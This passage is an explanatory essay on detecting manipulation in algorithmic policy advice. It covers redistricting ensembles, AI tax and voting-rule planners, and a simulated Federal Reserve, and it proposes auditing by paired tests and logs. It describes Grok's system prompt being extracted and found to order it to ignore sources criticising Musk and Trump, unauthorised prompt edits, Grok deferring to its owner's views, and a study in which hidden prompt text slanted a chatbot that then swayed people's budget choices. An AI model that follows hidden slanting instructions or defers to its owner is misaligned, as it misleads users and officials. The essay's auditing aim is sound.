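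The losses may make map-drawers leave themselves wider margins, but there is little sign that they will stop redrawing districts. By September, lawmakers in Mississippi and New York were already taking steps towards new maps. Retaliation does not restore neutral districts. California's map offset some of the Republican gains elsewhere by giving Republican voters in California less say.

### Utah's biased test

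Utah is the clearest recent case of a court acting on an ensemble. Its voters had passed Proposition 4, which bans maps favouring a party and lists neutral criteria in order of priority. In 2025, after the courts found that the legislature had wrongly gutted this law, legislators drew a replacement map with four safe Republican seats. Jowei Chen, a political scientist who testified for the plaintiffs, found that the map had more Republican districts than 99.94% of simulated maps drawn using Proposition 4's criteria, The Daily Beast reports.

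The legislature had also passed a law dictating which statistical tests to use. One of them, the partisan bias test, asks how the seats would divide if the statewide vote were tied. That is a reasonable question in a closely divided state, but Utah is heavily Republican. Suppose Democrats have 36% of the vote and most of them live around Salt Lake City. These invented maps show the Democratic share in each district:

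| | Districts 1 to 4 (%) | Democratic seats | Democratic seats if the vote were tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| City kept together | 54, 30, 30, 30 | 1 | 1 |
| City split four ways | 38, 37, 35, 34 | 0 | 2 |

The test simulates a tie by adding 14 points to the Democratic vote share in every district. The map that splits the city then gives each party two seats, so it passes as perfectly fair, while the map that keeps the city together fails. Yet in any real election, Democrats would win no seats under the map that splits the city.

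On 10 November 2025, Judge Dianna Gibson blocked both the legislature's map and the law on tests, according to Campaign Legal Center's summary in *Remedial Ruling and Order*. More generally, *Don't Trust A Single Gerrymandering Metric* (2024) argues that an outlier in the number of seats won is easy to interpret, but an outlier on a more abstract score may not mean that a party has won an extreme number of seats.

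Gibson ordered the state to use one of the plaintiffs' maps instead. The plaintiffs said they had derived it from 10,000 maps drawn by an algorithm that ignored party (Deseret News, 2025). Rob Axson, the state's Republican chairman, called it the work of activists unaccountable to Utahns. He had a point about the method's limits. An ensemble can show that a map is extreme, but it leaves thousands of ordinary maps to choose from, and whoever picks one can still favour a party.

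### Applying the method to other policy tools

Investigators could also use ensembles to check other recommendations. Suppose a town council uses a program to rank streets for resurfacing, with the stated goal of adding the most years of road life per pound. An auditor could generate thousands of lists that come close to achieving that goal, varying uncertain assumptions such as how fast potholes grow, and then calculate how much money each list would send to the wards the mayor needs to win. If the council's actual list gives those wards more money than 99% of the alternatives do, the mayor would need to explain why. The auditor would not need to see the program's code or instructions, so the same check could work on a list from an AI system.

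The check would miss false inputs. If the council had timed its road surveys to favour the mayor's wards, every list in the ensemble would share the error, and the council's real list would look normal.

Districts are also unusually easy to audit, because the law supplies many of the rules and anyone can count seats. People disagree much more about what a tax or an interest rate should achieve. For those policies, an auditor could run the comparison under several reasonable goals, much as the two experts in North Carolina used different rules, and be more suspicious of a recommendation that is extreme under all of them.

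Officials would have to state the goal before they saw the recommendation, because otherwise they could write a goal to fit the recommendation. In North Carolina, the redistricting committee approved its list of criteria, including one labelled "Partisan Advantage", after Hofeller had already used them to draw the map.

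## AI systems that recommend taxes and interest rates

Somebody has to tell a program what to aim for before it can recommend a tax or an interest rate. Researchers published the aims of two well-known research systems from the early 2020s. A more recent system imitates a real committee instead of maximising a formula. All three are experiments, but they give a good idea of what officials could change in such a tool and how much its advice would change as a result.

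### A tax planner in a toy economy

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, simulated a small world in which four or ten artificial workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. Some workers earn more per house than others. A separate program, the planner, sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years, and the workers share the revenue equally. (The journal version came out in 2022.)

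The workers and the planner learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A worker's reward rises with income after tax and falls with effort. The planner's reward is a measure of social welfare. The researchers tried two such measures, the workers' average well-being, with more weight on those who earned less, and equality multiplied by productivity. Training everyone at once is unstable because workers change their behaviour whenever taxes change, so the researchers let the workers get used to random tax rates before the planner started learning.

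In a simpler economy, where a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best tax, the planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the building world with four workers, the planner beat the Saez tax by 8% on the first measure and 12% on the second. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The planner achieved these gains even though high earners had learned to lower their taxes by shifting income from one year to another.

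Zheng and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the US federal income tax. The Saez tax always beat it on the first measure, but the federal tax often won on the second. An official who preferred either tax could therefore have made the software rank it higher by choosing the measure, without changing the data.

The planner's own schedule was also odd. With four workers, it set the highest rates on middle incomes and low rates on the incomes just below and above them. Zheng and colleagues conceded that they couldn't explain such schedules intuitively. This makes tuning harder to detect, because an untuned schedule may look as arbitrary as a tuned one. They warned that someone could manipulate a future, larger version to increase inequality and "hide this action behind the results of an AI system", and they wanted any real application to use code that outsiders can inspect. A companion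 paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), declined to endorse its policies for real use.

Later researchers have mostly replaced the small neural networks with language models. *LLM Economist* (2025) has a language model set seven tax brackets for 100 simulated workers. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner also did better than the Saez tax. But *Economic World Model* (2026) notes in an overview of the field that these are still simulated economies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the AI Economist's advantage depends on the welfare measure and on people responding only in ways the simulation allows. A real high earner can, for example, move abroad or hide income.

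### A rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind gave their system the more political goal of winning elections.

Four people play an investment game for real money. In each round, one player gets ten coins and the other three each get the same amount, between two and ten. Everyone decides how much to put into a shared fund, the fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. They play ten rounds under one rule and ten under another, then vote on which to use for a final set of rounds.

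The researchers recorded thousands of people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they contributed and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players, and tested it on new people:

| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for all | 66.2% |
| Payout in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Payout in proportion to the share of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |
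| A person trained and paid to win votes | 63.3% |
| An AI rule trained on purely self-interested players | 57.2% |

The winning rule mostly rewarded players for the share of their coins they gave, which helped the poorer ones. It paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half.

The timing of the vote makes this system fairly harmless, even though a system that maximises votes sounds like something an incumbent would want. The players voted after ten rounds of each rule, so they had seen its costs as well as its benefits. In Nordhaus's model, by contrast, voters go to the polls after the boom and before the slump.

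When coins were unequal, the AI rule in the last row of the table paid the three poorer players, a majority, and neglected the rich one. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, and the rule lost. It might have won if people had voted after a round or two.

A campaign could also use the simulated players. A party with a good enough model of the electorate could try thousands of budgets on it and keep the one that won the most votes. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a majority will vote itself benefits at a minority's expense, and they reject the idea of "AI government", in which software makes policy without human intervention.

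DeepMind's follow-up is encouraging for auditors because, at least in the game it used, good results did not require an opaque rule. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained a system to share out a common resource, studied what it had learned, and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. The simpler rule worked about as well and was more popular.

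### A simulated Federal Reserve

*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025) simulates the Fed's interest rate committee with language models. Each of the twelve voting members is a model with a profile based on the real member's career, speeches and past views. The simulated members receive current economic data, argue in ordinary English and vote. The committee has no measure of welfare to maximise, so anyone who wanted to tune it would have to alter the profiles, the data or the rules of the meeting.

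The first experiments replayed the Fed's July 2025 meeting, when the target range was 4.25% to 4.50%. Without political pressure, the simulated committee agreed unanimously on an average of 4.42%. With pressure, the average fell to 4.38%, and at least one member dissented in 88% of runs. Reuters' *In AI-simulated Fed meeting, political pressure polarises board* (2025) reported the split as the main finding.

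However, Kazinnik and Sinclair had built much of that result into the scenario. They tilted the chair's proposal towards lower rates, removed the chair's extra influence, and penalised members more for voting for higher rates than for lower ones. The simulated Christopher Waller cast the dissents, largely because they had given him a 90% chance of becoming the next chair and therefore a reason to please the president.

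A redesigned version is more informative. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) first checked the simulation against 218 real Fed meetings since 2000. Its average error was 0.083 percentage points, and it correctly predicted whether the Fed would raise, cut or hold its rate 91% of the time. At the 74 meetings where the Fed changed its rate, the average error was 0.128 points, compared with 0.37 for a forecast that always predicts no change.

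In a simulation of the July 2026 meeting, a president demanded a cut of one percentage point. When only the chair knew of the demand and proposed exactly what the president wanted, the other members voted the proposal down and the rate came out at 3.80%, compared with 3.81% without pressure. When every member knew of the demand, which contained no economic information, the rate fell by about a tenth of a point more. A public demand for a one-point rise had almost the same effect in the other direction.

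Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that voting rules can stop a captured chair but can't stop public pressure from changing what the members want. That may be true of the real Fed, but the 218 meetings are weak evidence for it. They show that the simulation predicts ordinary decisions well, but too few cases of heavy pressure have been documented to check whether it responds to pressure as people do.

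Language models recommended a different interest rate when the prompt mentioned what the president wanted. An official could get the same effect by adding a sentence about the president's wishes to the briefing given to the model, without access to its weights or training.

### What central banks and finance ministries use

The AI that central banks say they use in 2026 mostly forecasts and summarises, and people still choose the interest rate. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning model that the European Central Bank (ECB) has used in preparing monetary policy since the end of 2022. The model uses about 60 economic variables to estimate how likely inflation is to come out much higher or lower than the bank's experts expect. The Czech National Bank's model forecasts quarterly GDP with an average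 error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026).

Surveys give a mixed picture of how widely central banks use AI. Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* reports that most economics departments at the 31 central banks it covered in 2026 use some machine learning or AI alongside traditional models. But finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks* reports a November 2025 survey in which more than 60% of central banks said AI was not yet supporting their core operations. Those that did use it mainly summarised data or scanned markets. That survey covered only ten banks, and a forecasting model in the economics department may not count as a core operation.

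Less is publicly known about finance ministries. The statistical modelling that AlgorithmWatch found in Britain, Germany and Switzerland can influence a budget without anyone calling it a recommendation.

A tool can influence the interest rate without choosing it. If a model underestimates the risk of high inflation, a committee that trusts the model will see less reason to raise rates. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, asks who answers for a decision when AI has shaped the information behind it.

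### How one weight changes the advice

The following example is illustrative and does not describe any real government's tool. Suppose a finance ministry has a program that recommends a stimulus $s$, in percent of GDP, by finding the value that maximises

$$w_1 s - \frac{w_2 s^2}{2}$$

The first term is the gain that people feel before the election, and $w_1$ is the weight on it. The second is the cost that arrives later, such as debt and inflation, and $w_2$ is the weight on that. The cost grows with the square of the stimulus, so each extra bit does more harm than the last. The best stimulus is the point where one more unit adds as much cost as gain, $w_1 = w_2 s$, which gives

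$$s = \frac{w_1}{w_2}$$

With equal weights, the program recommends a stimulus of 1% of GDP. If somebody halves $w_2$, it recommends 2%, with the same data and the same model of the economy. Setting $w_1$ to 1, the program would score the options like this:

| Stimulus (% of GDP) | Score with $w_2 = 1$ | Score with $w_2 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.75 |

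A 2% stimulus scores no better than doing nothing under the original weights, but the altered weights make it the best option available, with twice the score that the original recommendation received. A minister who saw only the scores would think the advice had improved.

Doubling $w_1$ would also have raised the recommendation to 2%, so an auditor can't tell from the output which weight somebody changed. In this program the auditor could read both weights directly, but nothing inside a language model is labelled as the weight on later costs.

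### Moving the election date

An auditor who can't read the weights can still run the tool. In a paired test, the auditor gives it the same briefing twice and changes only the date of the election. Suppose somebody has set the program to halve $w_2$ whenever a vote is less than a year away:

| | Election in 6 months | Election in 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tool | 1% | 1% |
| Tuned tool | 2% | 1% |

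Only the tuned tool changes its advice when the election date is changed. Because the economic data are identical in both runs, a recession or a flood can't explain the difference. A human adviser can't be tested this way. If someone had asked Federal Reserve chair Arthur Burns what he would have done in December 1971 had the election been three years away, his answer would not have been reliable evidence.

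The auditor should try several dates, because a stimulus takes time to work and is most useful to an incumbent if it starts some time before the vote. If the person who tuned the tool paid as much attention to this delay as Nixon did, the tool might give unusual advice twelve months before an election and normal advice three months before.

A language model's answers also vary from run to run, so the auditor needs to run each version several times and compare the averages. This doesn't have to take long. Kazinnik and Sinclair ran each setting only five times, and pooling the results across settings was enough to detect a shift of a tenth of a point.

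The alternative is to wait and see whether the tool's advice keeps leaning the same way before elections. Suppose the tilt is 0.4 points of GDP, and the stimulus also varies by about 1 point from year to year for ordinary reasons. The number of elections needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 1}{0.4}\right)^2 = 49$$

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real tilt. With an election every four years, 49 elections take 196 years. Even this estimate is optimistic, since it assumes that the tool never changes and that the auditor knows exactly what a normal stimulus would have been. Researchers who study budget cycles get enough elections by pooling data from dozens of countries, but an auditor can't do that for a tool that only one ministry uses.

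A paired test removes the effect of the economy's ordinary ups and downs. If the tool's answers varied by 0.4 points from run to run, an auditor could detect the same tilt with the same reliability using about 16 runs of each version. The auditor could complete these runs in an afternoon, before the vote.

A difference between the two runs does not prove misconduct. A tool might reasonably advise against a complicated tax reform six months before an election because parliament will soon stop sitting. The auditor has to look at the tool's reasons as well as its recommendation, and ask whether those reasons would persuade someone who didn't care who won.

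### What a paired test can miss

A tool may respond to a proxy for the election date. If the auditor changes the stated date but leaves in opinion polls, a note about the minister's campaign schedule and a headline about party conferences, a language model can still infer that a vote is near. Even the date on the briefing may be enough. When Kazinnik and Sinclair gave their language model no economic data and asked it what the Fed had decided at each past meeting, it gave the correct rate change for 97.2% of them. A model trained on that much history will have learned the electoral calendar too.

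The auditor can shift all the dates by the same amount and remove the political news, but each change makes the briefing less like the one officials used. A better approach is to vary the details that could stand in for the election date, one at a time, and see which ones change the advice.

The test also misses a permanent tilt and altered input data, such as Argentina's inflation figures, because neither depends on the election date. To catch a permanent tilt, the auditor has to rerun the tool with the weights the government says it uses.

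Officials could also run the tool repeatedly, without altering it, and publish the answer they prefer. Suppose an untuned language model recommends a stimulus of 1% on average, but its answers typically vary by 0.4 points. If an official runs it 20 times and keeps the highest answer, that answer will be about 1.75% on average. The tool would pass any paired test, and the published recommendation would be a genuine output.

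Finally, the auditor may not test the version that officials used. A ministry could submit a copy that hasn't been tuned to help incumbents, or the company that supplies the model could update it without the ministry knowing. The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports that 69% of respondents in a survey of financial regulators and firms relied on OpenAI.

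The two versions of the simulated Fed show how much an update can change a tool's response to pressure. In the 2025 version, political pressure made the simulated members disagree more, while in the 2026 version, public pressure brought the results of different runs closer together. Both versions have the same name and purpose, but an auditor who assumed that test results from one applied to the other would have been wrong.

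### Logs, version records and reruns

Repeated runs are the easiest of these problems to solve. If the software automatically logs the inputs, full instructions and answer for every run, an auditor can see that the published 1.75% was the highest of 20. The auditor can then compare it with the other 19 answers, a small version of how experts in gerrymandering cases compare a disputed map with thousands of alternatives.

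A version record identifies the exact model, settings and code that produced an answer. One easy way to make one is with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. If the ministry publishes the hash before it makes a decision, the auditor can tell if the ministry later hands over a different copy. For a model that runs on a company's own computers, the ministry would need the company to keep the old version and confirm that it is the one the ministry used.

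An auditor outside the ministry can use the version record and the input log to rerun the tool. The auditor first checks that the recorded version and logged inputs produce roughly the published advice, then changes the election date in the inputs to see whether the advice changes. The auditor needs the log to know what officials asked, and the version record to be sure of testing the right tool.

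Kazinnik and Sinclair's forecasts show on a small scale why these records matter. Their recorded predictions pointed to a cut at the Fed's April 2026 meeting and a rise at its June meeting, but the Fed made neither change. A corrected version of the software, run afterwards, got both right. They disclosed both sets of results and said that the later set was retrospective, but a less scrupulous forecaster could have reported only the successes. In July they began freezing each forecast in a time-stamped repository in the week before the meeting. The first was 3.58%, which was within the 3.50% to 3.75% range that the Fed kept.

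Current advice to central banks covers part of this. Altiorem's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* summarises ten proposed steps, including keeping an inventory of AI tools, monitoring them regularly and reporting incidents. An auditor can use an inventory to see which tools exist, but not what anybody asked them in the month before an election. Zheng and colleagues wanted users of the AI Economist to publish a description of each trained model and its data, which would help with the version record.

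Officials can get around logging by trying out questions on a private chatbot account and using the official tool only once they know the answer. A log that the ministry can edit is also of little use, so a court of auditors or a similar body would have to hold a copy. Central banks have good reason to delay publishing their logs, because revealing an interest rate recommendation early could move markets. But an auditor could examine the logs confidentially straight away, so the check need not wait until after the vote.

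### The case for fixed rules

There is a serious argument, which predates AI tools, that they could make policy harder to manipulate, although the discussion so far has treated them as a new way to manipulate it.

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that even a well-meaning government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by committing to a rule. In one of their examples, a government announces that it will not build flood defences on a flood plain, so that nobody settles there. But people know that the government will want to protect any houses once they are built, so they build them anyway and the government then builds the defences.

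Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in 1983. In a simple version of their model, the government's cost is

$$\frac{a}{2}\pi^2 - b(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi^e$ again stand for actual and expected inflation. Inflation is harmful in itself, but a surprise rise in it boosts jobs. Whatever people expect, the government does best in the short run by choosing inflation of $b/a$, the same kind of ratio as the stimulus in the worked example. With $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 2, the outcomes are:

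| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A binding rule of zero inflation | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The government breaks its promise | 0% | 2% | −2 |
| People see it coming | 2% | 2% | 2 |

The government would prefer the outcome in the second row, but because people understand its incentives, it ends up with the outcome in the third, which has higher inflation and no extra jobs. Everyone is better off with a rule that the government can't break.

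Nixon also exploited human discretion when he pressured Burns. Threatening officials' careers or appointing friends doesn't change what a fixed formula recommends. If the formula is public, anyone can calculate its recommendation and see when the government departs from it. Platformonomics' *Bringing the Federal Reserve into the Agentic Era* (2026), a half-joking blog post, suggests letting an algorithm set interest rates, with an emergency override for the Fed's rate-setting committee. To use the override, the committee would have to tell Congress why it was stepping in, what it expected to happen and when it would hand control back. This reporting requirement is sensible, since nobody demanded anything like it from Burns.

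A policy rule can be simple. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, 2025) compared nine learning methods for setting interest rates in a model based on US data. One of the simplest methods, which amounts to a large table listing what to do in each economic situation, scored best, though the scores varied widely and the ranking is not firm. A central bank could publish a table like that in full.

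Somebody still has to choose $a$ and $b$, or $w_1$ and $w_2$. A government that can't pressure the committee each month can try to set the weights once, and a biased rule then applies at every meeting without further pressure. There are also no colleagues whose doubts could be recorded in the minutes, as those of Burns's colleagues were.

In a tool built from language models, the important choices may lie in the profiles of the simulated members rather than in explicit weights. Kazinnik and Sinclair gave their simulated committee a fictional economy with high inflation and rising unemployment, and replaced four of its twelve members. After four meetings, the rate was 1.68 percentage points higher when the four new members had a history of favouring high rates than when they had a history of favouring low ones. In a separate experiment, telling the committee to care only about inflation, and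 not jobs, changed the rate by only about 0.06 points per meeting. The comparison is uneven because the first effect built up over several meetings and the second is for a single meeting. Still, an auditor who checked only the tool's official goal could easily miss a change in the profiles that affected the rate much more.

No rule can cover every emergency, so policymakers need a way to override it, and that brings discretion back. Software's most useful contribution to the old debate over rules and discretion is probably the record it keeps. A government could publish the weights and profiles, and let changes take effect only after the next election, so that whoever made them could not be sure of benefiting. It would need an exception for real emergencies, but Brazil's experience in 2022 suggests that an incumbent with enough votes in Congress can get an emergency declared.

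## Grok's undisclosed instructions and US neutrality rules

In the best-documented case of a widely used AI system being told to shield people in power, a private company gave the instruction, not a government. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and runs inside X, the social network Musk also owns. In February 2025, when Musk was a senior adviser to President Trump, an X user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on the site and told it to print all its instructions for answering. eWeek reports that one of them was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

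VentureBeat credits the screenshots to a user who writes about AI and law under the name Wyatt Walls. Language models sometimes invent instructions when asked for them, so the screenshots alone would have been weak evidence. But Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, confirmed the instruction was real. According to Fortune (2025), he said an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out. He also said the employee had previously worked at OpenAI and hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture".

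Nobody outside xAI can check this explanation. If it is true, one employee could change how Grok answered a political question for everyone who used it. There is no evidence that Trump, the White House or any agency asked for the instruction. It is unclear whether Musk knew about it and what the motive was. The instruction protected the company's owner as well as the president, so the employee may only have wanted to spare Musk embarrassment.

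A paired test that swapped Trump's name for another politician's would probably have caught the instruction, but one that changed the election date would not have.

### Later incidents and government contracts

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt early that morning. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, prevent employees from editing them without a review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

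Two days before the change, the United States admitted its first group of white South Africans as refugees under a new Trump policy. The change suited the government's position, but the timing doesn't show that anyone in government was involved. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that Grok often contradicted Musk, including on immigration. This suggests that xAI had not thoroughly trained the model to reflect its owner's politics, and that a few lines of text were temporarily overriding its usual answers.

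By early July, xAI had changed the instructions again, this time deliberately, to make Grok assume some media reports were biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. One expert traced the shift to the new instructions, which were public by then. Publishing the instructions made the cause easier to find but didn't stop xAI from tilting the answers.

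On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI later blamed an update to the code around the model. Days after the posts, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told it to do this. xAI said that when users asked for Grok's opinion, the model looked up what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match their views. A published prompt can therefore be accurate and still not explain why a model defers to its owner.

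On 14 July, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. That September, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, agreed a price of 42 cents per agency for 18 months of Grok. Neither deal is evidence that officials wanted a slanted chatbot or received one. But the prompts on GitHub are for Grok's public products, and outsiders can't tell whether the government versions use the same ones.

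### Why users found the February instruction so quickly

Users found the instruction in Grok 3 within about a week of the model's release. By comparison, the transcripts of Nixon's conversations with Burns took 34 years to appear.

The instruction was easier to discover because it was written in English and Grok could repeat it. In a post quoted by Windows Central, Babuschkin said that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. A very large number of people also used the same product, so one of them was likely to eventually ask Grok an awkward question about its owner.

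Suppose xAI had instead trained Grok on thousands of example answers that discounted critics of Musk and Trump. The preference would then be spread across the model's weights rather than written in an instruction that Grok could print. Users might notice that its answers favoured the two men, but they couldn't easily tell whether someone had intended this. Finding a goal that was trained into a model takes specialised tests by people with good access to it.

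A version supplied only to government would have far fewer users, nearly all of them government staff or contractors. The contract could also forbid the supplier from discussing it. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), a draft contract clause, would have required suppliers to treat any model customised for the government as the government's confidential information. This is reasonable, since a customised model could reveal sensitive data. But if a supplier's employee noticed a slanted instruction, publishing it as Wyatt Walls did could put the company in breach of contract.

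A government could publish the system prompts of its own tools, but people might use them to get the answers they want, as with Colombia's poverty score. Readers would also need a version record to confirm that the published prompt was the one in use.

### Whether a slanted assistant changes decisions

Slanted advice would matter little if officials ignored it. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people ignore such advice. The researchers recruited 299 Americans online, half Republicans and half Democrats, and randomly assigned each to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither. They created the slant by adding hidden text to the participants' messages, a method close to what happened with Grok.

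In the main task, participants imagined that they were a mayor with money left to divide among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, showed it to the chatbot, discussed it in at least three messages, and then made a final decision. These were the average changes among people whose chatbot leaned against their own party, in percentage points of the budget:

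| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All but the last figure were clearly different from zero. If the city had $100 million to divide, the Democrats would have taken nearly $6 million from education after a conversation that typically lasted about five messages. Fisher and colleagues also compared the slanted chatbots with the neutral one for each party and each part of the budget, and 12 of the 16 differences were statistically significant.

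The slanted chatbots emphasised different considerations from the neutral one, but their persuasion techniques were not noticeably different. The conservative version talked about safe streets and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal version about fairness and vulnerable residents. An official could check every fact in such advice and find nothing wrong. AlgorithmWatch complains that government guidance on chatbots often warns about errors and discrimination but rarely explains how to spot an answer that is accurate yet skewed. It recommends trying several prompts for the same task, which is sensible but helps less when a hidden instruction affects every answer.

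Noticing the slant did not seem to protect people. About 54% of those with a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and they were swayed about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected, but clearly so in only one comparison, among Democrats in a separate task about unfamiliar political topics. Both results are tentative because the researchers couldn't assign awareness or knowledge at random and the groups were small.

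The neutral chatbot also moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on two obscure policies that liberals tend to support, so the liberal chatbot had no detectable effect beyond that. A model can therefore influence people politically even when nobody has told it to take sides.

It is unclear how far these results apply to real officials. The participants were spending imaginary money, and Fisher and colleagues measured their choices right after the conversation. A finance ministry also has specialists who would question an odd proposal. But its staff may use the same assistant every day, and current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5. Almost half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, and only a fifth asked for facts. A busy adviser could easily do the same.

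*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide social budgets for Spain and Germany to test whether the models' preferences matched those countries' welfare systems and whether governments could safely use them for decision support. It did not test whether people followed the models' advice, so it doesn't show whether the shifts Fisher and colleagues found would be larger or smaller with recent models.

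### The executive order on neutral AI

On 23 July 2025, about two weeks after Grok's posts about Hitler, Trump signed an executive order on political slant in AI, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order is about slant from the left. Its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people.

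The order tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", means that models must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

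That exception might have covered Grok's February instruction. Anyone could get Grok to print it, so a developer could reasonably argue that it was "readily accessible" to users, even though most would never have thought to ask. The instruction would still have had to satisfy the truth-seeking principle, which is hard to reconcile with telling a model to ignore sources because of whom they criticise.

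The White House budget office explained how to apply the order that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, sets out a minimum that agencies must request from every vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use;
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, often called a card;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

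An agency may ask for more, such as the system prompt, bias test results, and any changes a reseller has made to the model. The order named disclosure of the system prompt as one way for vendors to comply, but the guidance lets each agency decide whether to request it. The minimum package would probably not have revealed Grok's February instruction unless a user had noticed its effects and reported them.

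Each agency judges for itself whether a model complies. Contracts should make compliance a condition of payment, so that an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a problem. The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them when practicable. Some of the Pentagon's uses of Grok could therefore fall outside the rules.

### How agencies applied the rules in 2026

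The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) went well beyond the minimum. Its contract clause, which took effect in May, bars models from systematically favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. Contractors must test for bias, using "prompt pairs" (a kind of paired test) where feasible, and repeat their checks every year. They must also describe their system prompts if the department asks, and provide tools for logging how staff use the model. An auditor looking for tuning would want much the same things, but the results and logs go to the department, not to anyone outside the government.

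GSA's clause matters more because it applies to contracts that many agencies use. It changed a good deal during the year. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compared the March draft with one from June, and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, described the version that GSA issued at the end of September:

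| | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality | Ensure neutrality | Make "reasonable efforts" to ensure factual accuracy and objectivity |
| Ban on ideological slant | Yes, naming DEI | Yes, without naming DEI | Mostly gone |
| Government may run its own tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government may suspend use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

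Industry objected to the stricter duty. CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, pointed out that most of its members build on or use other companies' models, so they cannot guarantee that a model is neutral. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles".

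The final clause took effect on 19 October. Vendors must now tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias in a model's answers. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. The clause may also change again because GSA still has to go through formal rulemaking, as *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains.

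The order still directs agencies to require both principles in their contracts. The Department of Energy's clause does so, but GSA's clause no longer contains most of the language against partisan slant. It still includes a general duty to be accurate and a broad power for the government to test models and stop using them.

### Who decides what counts as neutral

Supporters of the order have a reasonable case. A handful of companies supply the models that officials use, and the Grok incidents show that a company, or even one employee, can tilt a model's political answers overnight. A government that buys advice should be able to require that the seller not slant it. The order also applies only to what the government buys. Taken literally, its ban on partisan judgments would protect a future Democratic administration from a conservative model as much as it protects the current one from a liberal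 model.

Critics worry about enforcement as well as the definition. An article in Lawfare calls the guidance a good starting point but objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get "a free pass". The guidance does tell agencies to amend those contracts where practicable, and at the latest when they extend them, but a vendor with a long contract might not face the new terms for years.

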